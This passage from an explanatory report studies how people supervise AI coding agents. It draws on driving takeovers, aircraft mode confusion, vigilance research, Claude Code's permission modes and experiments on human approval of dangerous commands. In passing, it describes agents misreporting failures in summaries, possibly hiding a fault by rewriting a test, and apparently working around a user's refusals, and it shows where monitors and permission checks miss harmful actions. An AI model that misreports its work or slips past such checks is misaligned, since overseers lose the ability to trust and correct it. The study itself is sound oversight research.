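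Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long. The decline is gentle and mostly affects efficiency and the driver's experience, since safety stays high. If the request comes too early, however, a driver who can see nothing wrong may ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose this curve based on the general pattern of the studies they reviewed, and they did not fit it to data. Still, it is a reason to adjust the time budget to the driver and the situation, as they recommend, instead of choosing one number for everybody.

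### A driver looks at a scene, a supervisor reads a history

The stages of a takeover are the same for an agent's supervisor as for a driver, but they take very different shares of the time. A keystroke will stop most agents, so moving takes almost no time. A supervisor at the keyboard could therefore have a takeover time of a second or two and still not know what to do next. The effect of a handheld device is unlikely to matter here. The finding that memory tasks don't slow drivers may not apply either, because drivers spend much of the takeover getting their hands back to the controls. A supervisor spends nearly all of it understanding the situation, and another demanding mental task could interfere with that.

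A driver who looks up can see the van, the next lane and the speedometer, and little that happened ten minutes ago affects what the driver should do now. An agent's supervisor has to reconstruct a series of actions, because the latest one often makes sense only in light of earlier ones. Suppose the developer in the billing example returns to find the agent rewriting a test. This is sensible if the old test was wrong, but not if the agent is hiding a fault. Telling which may depend on knowing how the agent decided to treat incomplete customer records 150 actions earlier, and the screen shows only the current step. Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early for their shifts, had a problem more like the developer's than the driver's.

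There is no body of direct measurements for agents comparable to the 520 averages for drivers. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy counted how often people interrupted Claude Code, but those counts don't show how long people needed to understand the work. Experiments on reviewing finished work come closer, and people who found silent faults in that work spent minutes rather than seconds. But finding a fault is a different task from resuming control of work in progress. A useful experiment would interrupt supervisors without warning and time how long they took to give a correct instruction, rather than to press the first key, which would show very little.

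Without such data, an invented example can at least show the scale. Suppose an agent completes 12 actions a minute, or one every five seconds.

| Time until the supervisor has caught up | Actions the agent completes meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds, the average for drivers | 0 or 1 |
| 25.7 seconds, the slowest driver without time pressure | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 120 |
| 30 minutes, the longest preparation by plant operators | 360 |

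The table treats the catching-up time as fixed, but while the agent keeps working there is more and more to read. If *B* actions are waiting, the supervisor reads *r* actions a minute and the agent adds *a* actions a minute, then

minutes needed to catch up = *B* / (*r* − *a*).

If 200 actions are waiting and the agent adds 12 a minute, a supervisor reading at a brisk 20 a minute needs 200 / (20 − 12) = 25 minutes to catch up. The agent adds 300 actions in that time, so the supervisor reads 500. At the same reading speed, a person supervising two such agents never catches up, because together they produce 24 actions a minute.

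### When does an agent's supervisor run out of time?

Pausing the agent changes this calculation, because the supervisor can then read the 200 actions in ten minutes while no new ones arrive. A driver can't pause the traffic, and a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. For much of an agent's work, then, the supervisor can take as long as they want. This is a strong reason not to apply the driving figures directly to agents, and it makes careful oversight of an agent look easier than careful oversight of a car.

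The advantage disappears when the agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If a permission prompt appears first, the supervisor can take an hour over it. Without the prompt, the computer may run the command a fraction of a second after the agent writes it. Even the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.69 seconds, could be too slow, and those drivers didn't have to read anything. So an attentive person with a finger on the stop key doesn't provide the same protection as a prompt. Only an automated reviewer or a technical restriction can act quickly enough to replace the prompt.

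Pausing the agent also may not stop what it has started. Once somebody has installed the faulty billing program, it will keep skipping customers even while the agent is paused. The time budget now lasts until the next monthly bills go out. This is much longer than a driver has, but it helps only if somebody discovers the fault before then. As with a silent failure in a car, time is passing while the person has no reason to act.

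Other deadlines come from the workplace. Suppose a developer has four agents waiting for answers and a manager who expects the work by evening. The agents could wait all night, but if the developer feels able to spend only ten seconds on a request that takes ten minutes to understand, the deadline is in effect ten seconds. The same applies when an agent stops by itself and hands the decision back, as Codex sometimes does after a refusal. Drivers who had more time generally used it to look around before acting. Supervisors will probably do the same only if their employer accepts that agents sometimes stand idle.

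This also affects how far the inverted curve in the driving review applies. A long time budget does little harm in driving, where it may annoy the driver or delay traffic slightly. With agents, it reduces output, which managers can measure, but the mistakes it prevents are ones they never see. A company that looks only at output will tend to set the time budget too short.

### The history grows with the task

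Supervisors have more to reconstruct when agents can complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this ability with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by how long the task would take a human expert. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would increase it roughly tenfold in a year if that continued.

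A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a human expert. The agent may finish in a fraction of that time, which makes it harder for a person to follow what it is doing. Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time an expert would need to do it. A one-hour task then takes six minutes to check, and a 27-hour task takes 2 hours and 42 minutes. The tenth is a guess, and the true share will vary with the task. But unless checking becomes much faster, supervisors will need far longer to catch up as agents take on longer tasks.

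Failures at this length are also common, since the model's horizon is defined as the task length at which it fails half the time. METR can identify these failures because its tasks come with a way to score the answer. An ordinary supervisor often lacks this and has to work out from the history whether the attempt failed, and where.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed METR's March estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to estimate how long a person would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the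 human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If an error of that size affected the latest figure, the true horizon could be about 12 hours, and checking a task of that length would still take more than an hour in the example above.

Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters a good deal for forecasts of what models will be able to do, but less to a supervisor, who mainly needs to know how much work there is to read. Human hours are a reasonable rough guide to that.

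Supervisors have less history to review at once if they check more often. In the example, checking after each hour's worth of work would take six minutes each time, and the total would still be 2 hours and 42 minutes. The supervisor would find a wrong assumption made in the first hour before the agent had built another 26 hours' worth of work on it, but would have to interrupt other activities 27 times. Reading the agent's own summary at the end is tempting because it takes only a minute or two, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such reports sometimes conceal failures.

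## How do people lose track of what the automation is allowed to do?

A supervisor can read an agent's whole history and still be wrong about what it can do next without asking. That depends on its settings, which the supervisor may have chosen weeks ago or never chosen. Airline pilots have had a similar problem since the 1980s, when computerised cockpits gave them autopilots that could fly an aircraft in many ways.

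*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's manner of behaving. Turning on caps lock, for example, puts a keyboard in a different mode. Someone who types a password without noticing that caps lock is on makes a mode error, an action that suits one mode when the device is in another. The error comes from mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in.

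An airliner is in several modes at once, because separate systems control its engine power, direction and height. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites a Boeing estimate of about 25 modes on a typical airliner. If five of them controlled power, ten direction and ten height, there would be 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 combinations, though an aircraft would rule some out.

Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three causes. People misidentify the current mode, don't understand how the system behaves in it, or fail to predict what the next mode change will do. A pilot can therefore read the mode's name correctly on the display and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do.

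### What pilots knew about their autopilots

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They used a Boeing 737-300 trainer that had the relevant instruments but did not move. Fourteen of the pilots had flown that aircraft for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

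Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. But when Sarter and Woods asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 said they would pull the throttles back and brake, forgetting to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again below 64 knots but leaves them where the pilot puts them above that speed, so the same response would have worked a few seconds later. The other four pilots gave the right answer, though one did not know why it was right.

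Most of the other tests also measured what pilots could predict. Five of the 20 pilots could name both important mode indications that appear during takeoff, and three could name neither. Fourteen suggested at least one way of leaving the automatic approach mode that would not have worked, which could waste vital time if a controller ordered them to turn away from another aircraft. In one test of what pilots noticed, the simulator lost the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to realise, although they were looking at the display from which the guidance had disappeared.

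Experience helped pilots avoid some mistakes. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would achieve it. They did this nine times in all. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks that Sarter and Woods set.

Rosenkrans cites a Boeing finding that pilots failed to detect 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the name of the new mode. Rosenkrans also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered changes to the vertical mode that the pilots had not commanded. The cockpit displayed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

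### Why changes that nobody ordered are hard to track

A simple device changes mode only when its user does something, which gives the user a reason to check the result. An autopilot may also change mode on its own, when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude or to keep it within safe limits. Pilots are too busy to watch the mode display continuously, so they look at it when they expect a change. If they don't expect a change, they will probably miss it and then misidentify the mode the autopilot is in.

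A pilot can make this kind of error by doing nothing while the automation does something unexpected. In one report that Rosenkrans quotes, a Boeing 737 was turning towards an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from another aircraft's wake. The autopilot system left the mode that would have ended the turn at that heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller intervened, when the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course.

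Pilots can also cause a change without knowing it, because the same input can have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe a 1990 crash at Bangalore, India, in which the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Selecting an altitude at that point put the aircraft into a descent mode that idled the engines and ignored the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

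### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in good visibility. According to UPI's *NTSB* (2013), the pilot at the controls had flown more than 9,000 hours but only 43 on the 777. An instructor monitored the approach from the other seat, and a third pilot observed.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying tried to bring it down faster. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes what followed:

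| What the pilot did | What the pilot wanted | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected a mode called "flight level change speed" | A faster descent | Began to climb, because the aircraft was below the selected altitude |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | An end to the climb | Switched the autothrottle to HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed |
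| Pointed the nose down | A return to the correct path | Left the engines at idle |

The selected altitude was 3,000 feet, the height the aircraft should climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. According to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, the autothrottle had already changed from its speed mode to its thrust mode when the pilot chose "flight level change speed". It therefore changed mode twice without the pilot directly selecting either change.

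None of the three pilots noticed the change to HOLD, so they were still relying on the autothrottle to protect their speed when that protection was no longer active. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the case, writes that each later said the autothrottle should have engaged automatically and maintained the approach speed.

At 500 feet, the airspeed could still seem to support that belief. It had been falling quickly and had just reached 137 knots, the correct approach speed and the one a working autothrottle would have held. But the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Under Asiana's rules, the crew should have abandoned the landing. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft no longer could. It struck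 the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

All three causes in Degani and colleagues' account were present. The crew missed the change to HOLD, they thought the autothrottle would activate by itself if the speed fell, and the pilot flying did not foresee the effects of selecting the new mode or pulling back the levers.

Other professionals shared the misunderstanding. FlightGlobal reported that a US government test pilot had not understood the same feature on the Boeing 787, and that the head of training at a large 777 operator doubted it was widely known. In an account published by Informa Markets, a participant in the NTSB's investigation recalls asking a 777 captain about it four years after the crash and getting the wrong answer.

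An ordinary step in Asiana's procedures would have restored the protection by accident. Crews had to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, doing so would have reset the autothrottle. AIN also suggests that the instructor missed the original mode change because they were probably waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further.

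Mode error was only part of the NTSB's explanation. The probable cause it gave included the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late attempt to climb away. Contributing factors included fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and a crew that watched it could have pushed the levers forward without knowing anything about HOLD. But people have less reason to watch the airspeed if they believe the automation is controlling it.

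### Six modes in one coding agent

Claude Code has six permission modes. The table shows who approves each kind of action, according to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026:

| Mode | Shell command | File edit in the project folder | Delegated subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user | The user | No separate check described |
| Accept edits | The user, except for common file commands inside the folder | Nobody | No separate check described |
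| Plan | The automated reviewer if available, otherwise the user | Blocked until the user approves the plan | No separate check described |
| Auto | The automated reviewer | Nobody | The automated reviewer |
| Don't ask | A saved rule, or else Claude Code refuses | A saved rule, or else Claude Code refuses | No separate check described |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Even this table leaves out exceptions. Harmless commands that only read files generally need no approval, and allow rules can approve other commands in advance. Edits to certain protected files, such as the agent's own settings files, follow stricter rules in most modes.

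An agent can delegate a subtask to a second agent, called a subagent. In auto mode, the reviewer checks the subtask's description before the subagent starts, then the subagent's actions, and finally its work and report. If the final check finds a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning attached. A subagent's settings can specify a permission mode, but auto mode ignores that setting.

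The names of the modes make them harder to identify. In settings files, the value for manual mode is "default", although most interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the menu shows "Accept edits" instead of "Manual" because those sessions approve file edits in advance in every mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also describes a fault in versions before 2.1.202 that could show the wrong mode to people who used the website or phone app to follow a session on their own computer. Only the label was wrong, and prompts still appeared according to the real mode.

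A user can also read the label correctly but misunderstand what it means. In plan mode, the agent is supposed to research and propose changes without making them, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. But if the user started the session in a terminal with the bypass mode available, Claude Code does not enforce the block, even though the screen still shows plan mode. The agent is still told not to edit, but if it tries anyway, the edit goes through without a prompt.

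Like the altitude selector at Bangalore, the keyboard shortcut for changing modes has an effect that depends on when it is used. Pressing Shift+Tab in plan mode normally exits that mode. But if the agent has presented a plan and is waiting for an answer, the same keys approve the plan, and the agent starts editing. The September documentation said only that the shortcut leaves plan mode without approving anything. The November version warns users to press Escape first.

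### One allow rule with two meanings

An allow rule can have different effects in manual mode and auto mode. Suppose the developer on the billing project is tired of approving Python commands and saves a rule that allows any command beginning with "python". In manual mode, the agent can now run any Python program without an approval prompt.

The developer later starts a session in auto mode. Claude Code sets the broad rule aside so that the automated reviewer checks the Python commands, but the rule remains unchanged in the settings file.

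The agent then reaches a step that involves real customer records, so the developer switches back to manual mode, which Anthropic recommends for "reviewing every action yourself". The rule immediately applies again. If the agent runs a Python program that deletes old records, neither the developer nor the reviewer sees the command before it runs. The developer chose the mode that sounds more cautious, but the switch removed the only check on Python commands.

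Anthropic has a good reason to set the rule aside, and the documentation explains what happens. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, stay in effect in both modes. But many users saved broad rules while manual mode was the default and have probably had little reason to think about them since.

In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt, so the command runs only because the rule allows it. In bypass mode, the rule has no effect because the command would run anyway.

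The mode also determines whether an instruction typed to the agent is enforced. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, but an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload the changes) affects only what the model tries to do. In auto mode, however, the reviewer also reads the instruction and blocks actions that violate it. A user who switches to manual mode loses that enforcement and has to catch the upload at a permission prompt, which won't appear if an allow rule covers the action.

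### When an agent's mode changes by itself

Many users had not asked for auto mode to become the default. Claude Code announces the change with a notice at the top of the first affected session, and in a terminal the notice appears only once. After that, the status bar shows the current mode, but a user who still expects prompts has to notice that they are missing. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, the pilots who lost the guidance signal also had to notice that it was gone, and some took minutes.

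Other changes happen during a session. If the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. When the user approves a prompted action, auto mode resumes and the reviewer handles later decisions again. In manual mode, approving an action once affects only that action, so someone who comes back from lunch and approves a prompt could reasonably expect to see the next command too, but it may run without a prompt.

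Different situations trigger the two limits. If a reviewer blocked 1% of actions at random, the chance of it blocking any particular three in a row would be one in a million, so three consecutive blocks suggest that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer doesn't allow. But the same reviewer would reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 actions, even if nothing was wrong. So when prompts return, the agent may be misbehaving, or the session may just have been long.

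A developer can also run Claude Code from a script, with nobody there to answer a prompt. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, such a run ended once it reached either limit. According to the November documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. A developer who remembers the March design might still rely on that stop as a safeguard.

Anthropic also changed who decides when an agent in auto mode tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder. In September, the automated reviewer approved or blocked these deletions. By late November, Claude Code asked the user in the terminal and refused the deletion if they didn't answer within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refused later attempts without asking, until the user sent a new message.

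Most of these automatic changes produce more prompts or refusals. They may confuse or delay the user, but they are safer than the change to HOLD, which left nothing controlling the aircraft's speed. Losing a typed instruction is a more worrying exception. The reviewer finds instructions such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation before each decision. In a long session, Claude Code may compress the earlier conversation to save space, and the instruction can disappear. The restriction is then missing from what the reviewer reads, although the user remembers setting it and never lifted it. For anyone who needs a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a saved rule that forbids the action.

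### How well do users understand these settings?

In a survey of 115 software professionals reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 73.0% thought they fully understood how agents behave and 24.3% thought they partly did. Almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed at length before the survey described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups answered different kinds of question, so the gap is only suggestive, but people may find it easier to claim full understanding by ticking a box than by explaining it to an interviewer.

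Many interviewees understood what they could see, such as the changed code, but were less sure how the agent decided when to ask for permission. One found individual permission messages clear but no longer knew what the agent was doing once they bypassed permissions. Another could not tell what subagents were doing or what their instructions were, and wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. In the survey, eight people said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, though they may have been working in modes where agents rarely ask.

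Salerno and colleagues recorded what people believed about their own understanding, which does not measure mode confusion directly. Sarter and Woods gave pilots a situation and checked their answers. An equivalent test for agents would be to ask a user in manual mode whether a Python command will produce a prompt, then compare the answer with the settings file. There is good evidence that agents have the features that cause mode confusion, and some evidence that users feel unsure. Without such tests, we can only infer from aviation how often users are wrong about the mode and how much harm results.

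Mode errors could be either less or more common with agents than in cockpits. Six permission modes are easier to learn than 25 flight modes, and a user can usually stop an agent to check its settings, which a pilot on final approach cannot do. But pilots must train on a particular aircraft before they fly passengers in it, while anybody can install a coding agent and start using it without training. Users may also run several sessions at once, each in a different mode, and an update can change what a familiar mode does.

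One interviewee described something close to mode confusion. They were using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and they refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found an acceptable alternative that needed no permission, since agents normally look for another way to do a task when a user blocks the first. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limits they had tried to set.

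## How many dangerous actions do people catch when they approve each one?

If a developer keeps Claude Code in manual mode and deletes every allow rule, permission prompts appear for nearly all commands that could change something. The developer then has to spot the dangerous command among the harmless ones. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people succeed at this.

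The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

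The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that the program blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the program allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
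| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the program could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. So adding a human approver to every session would have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points over the program alone.

People refused six of the 116 commands that the program missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. If what people caught had been unrelated to what the program caught, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, adding more to the program's catches. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, so the commands that the program missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

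If the program had needed a person's approval to block a command, the result would have been far worse. It would have stopped only the 137 commands in the top left cell, or 13.0%. That figure is too low, because a warning from the program would make many people look harder. But it shows that adding a person can lower the catch rate as well as raise it, depending on who can overrule whom.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The program's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers, and that could explain some of the drop instead of a loss of attention.

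### A decline that psychologists have seen before

The British air force had a similar problem with radar in 1943. Operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines, and to find out why, the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his work as the first experimental study of how people's ability to detect rare events falls over time.

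Participants watched a pointer that moved one step a second round a plain white face, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a skip. People caught about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second, and their detection rate then fell more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch.

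A half-hour break fully restored their performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) add in *The vigilance decrement* that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. A developer who approves a harmful command may get no such feedback if the damage isn't visible, and an instruction to "read every prompt carefully" is the kind of urging that didn't work.

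A falling catch rate can have more than one cause. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the criterion is how suspicious a request has to look before they refuse it. The standard measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(share of dangerous requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused),

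where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

Suppose Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, about as often as ordinary users refuse a prompt. With a catch rate of 17%, their sensitivity was −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93. If they still refused 3% of harmless prompts when their catch rate had fallen to 5%, their sensitivity fell to −1.64 + 1.88 = 0.24, and they could barely tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. But if by then they refused only 0.5% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity was −1.64 + 2.58, or about 0.93 again. In that case, they were as good at recognising danger as before but more reluctant to refuse.

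Anthropic published the catch rates without the share of harmless prompts that testers refused, so we can't tell whether testers were worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) or needed more evidence before refusing (a stricter criterion). Psychologists have argued over the same question since the 1960s. Klein and Feltmate describe a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or have turned to something else. In the data, such gaps look much like lower sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion.

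### Rare targets and reliable machines

A skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Searching an X-ray or a scan of a suitcase for something dangerous is a closer comparison. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that such images also remain until the examiner moves on.

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Later studies found that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe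 trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked directly at the relevant area for more than a third of the cancers they missed. Someone reading a permission prompt could likewise glance at the first word of a long command and click "allow". Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in short runs of images where targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also caused more false alarms.

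Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's result. An observer who catches only 60% of rare targets still does more than four times as well as the testers did. People in the search experiments knew what they were looking for and had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers had a coding job to finish and didn't know they were being tested on the prompts.

Having other work to do made a large difference in an experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed either low or high throughout for some people, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for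 others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been steady caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths among those whose automation kept changing. But when people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation was steady or not. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other work had stopped checking a system that seemed predictable.

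A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found this complacency in both experts and beginners and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. Coding agents create the same conditions, since nearly all their requests are harmless and the person answering them is usually working on something else.

Anthropic's experiment can't show how much each of these effects contributed. To separate them, researchers would have to independently vary session length, the share of dangerous prompts and the amount of other work. All three effects would lower the catch rate, so a low rate under these conditions is unsurprising.

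### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers' approvals may have been partly a sensible response to low stakes, and the same people might have refused more on a system they cared about. A command that wipes a folder is much less alarming in an environment somebody else built for a study than on a developer's own computer. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the practitioners they surveyed were more likely to grant a request when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment, and some of their interviewees said they paid less attention there.

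It also isn't clear how much they knew about commands. Anthropic's article calls them testers, but the caption of a chart from the article, reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, calls them developers. Someone who doesn't know what a command does can't tell that it is dangerous, however carefully they read it. Experienced developers have a similar problem with the uninformative prompts that Zhong and colleagues described.

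Knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more or less likely to catch dangerous actions. Brian Shackel, a psychologist who took Mackworth's clock test during a sleep study in 1952, later wrote that people in experiments always feel judged and will find any way to do well, according to Gizmodo. Some testers may have read more carefully than usual, while others probably tried to finish the coding work quickly, which refusing a command doesn't help them do.

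Planting one command per person also tests only whether people notice an obvious danger that arrives without warning, as a real one would, and not whether they notice an agent slowly drifting from its task or a harmless-looking edit that stops some customers from getting a bill. Because each person saw only one planted command, the test also can't show whether people become more careful after a bad experience.

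Anthropic had an interest in the result. It published the result a week before making auto mode the default, in an article that argued for the change. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic decided what to test and what to report. If the test commands closely matched the dangers that Anthropic's reviewer program was designed to block, the test would have favoured the program.

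These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate of what a developer would catch at work. They cast much less doubt on the finding that the program did better, because even if people working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still stop only 54%. Willison, a programmer who is often sceptical about agent security, accepted that the program was better than constant approvals but pointed out that it still let 11% through.

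Developers' reports of their own habits are a little more flattering. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most (76.6%) said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. But a third admitted they had become less careful over time, and people tend to understate such lapses.

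Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the survey of 203 users that CodeReport Global described. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The knowledge itself probably doesn't cause the carelessness, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

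### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nobody outside the company appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. The closest independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its task and seven went beyond it.

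One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and let 94.1% of the necessary ones through. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions automatically and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions. The table shows how many people in each group approved them:

| Unrequested action | Approved by people who saw all 18 actions | Approved by people who saw only the model's 10 |
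|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% |

The catch rate of about 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, even though these participants had no technical background. Several differences could explain this. Unrequested actions were common, making up more than a third of the total. There were only 18 prompts, each described the action in plain language, and participants had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. Research on vigilance and rare targets suggests that these conditions should help. Some of the actions were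 fairly harmless, though, so a person who approved a call to the airport may just have thought it was a good idea.

In the second group, a model flagged actions and a person decided whether to allow them. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people approved them 46% of the time. They had fewer prompts to answer than the first group but were no stricter. The small difference between the groups could be chance, and the prompts did not tell people that the model had flagged the action as a problem. If the model had blocked every action it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three that the task needed.

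A third group of 35 people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. Yan cautions that the comparison is imperfect because the "never" rules had already removed some of the actions people most disliked.

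Psychologists call it *habituation* when people respond less to something that keeps happening, and there are signs of it in reviews of agents' code too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more of this code over time and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper argues that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. This isn't conclusive, because better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The paper doesn't rule out that some of the drop in effort was rational.

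### What the automated reviewer does

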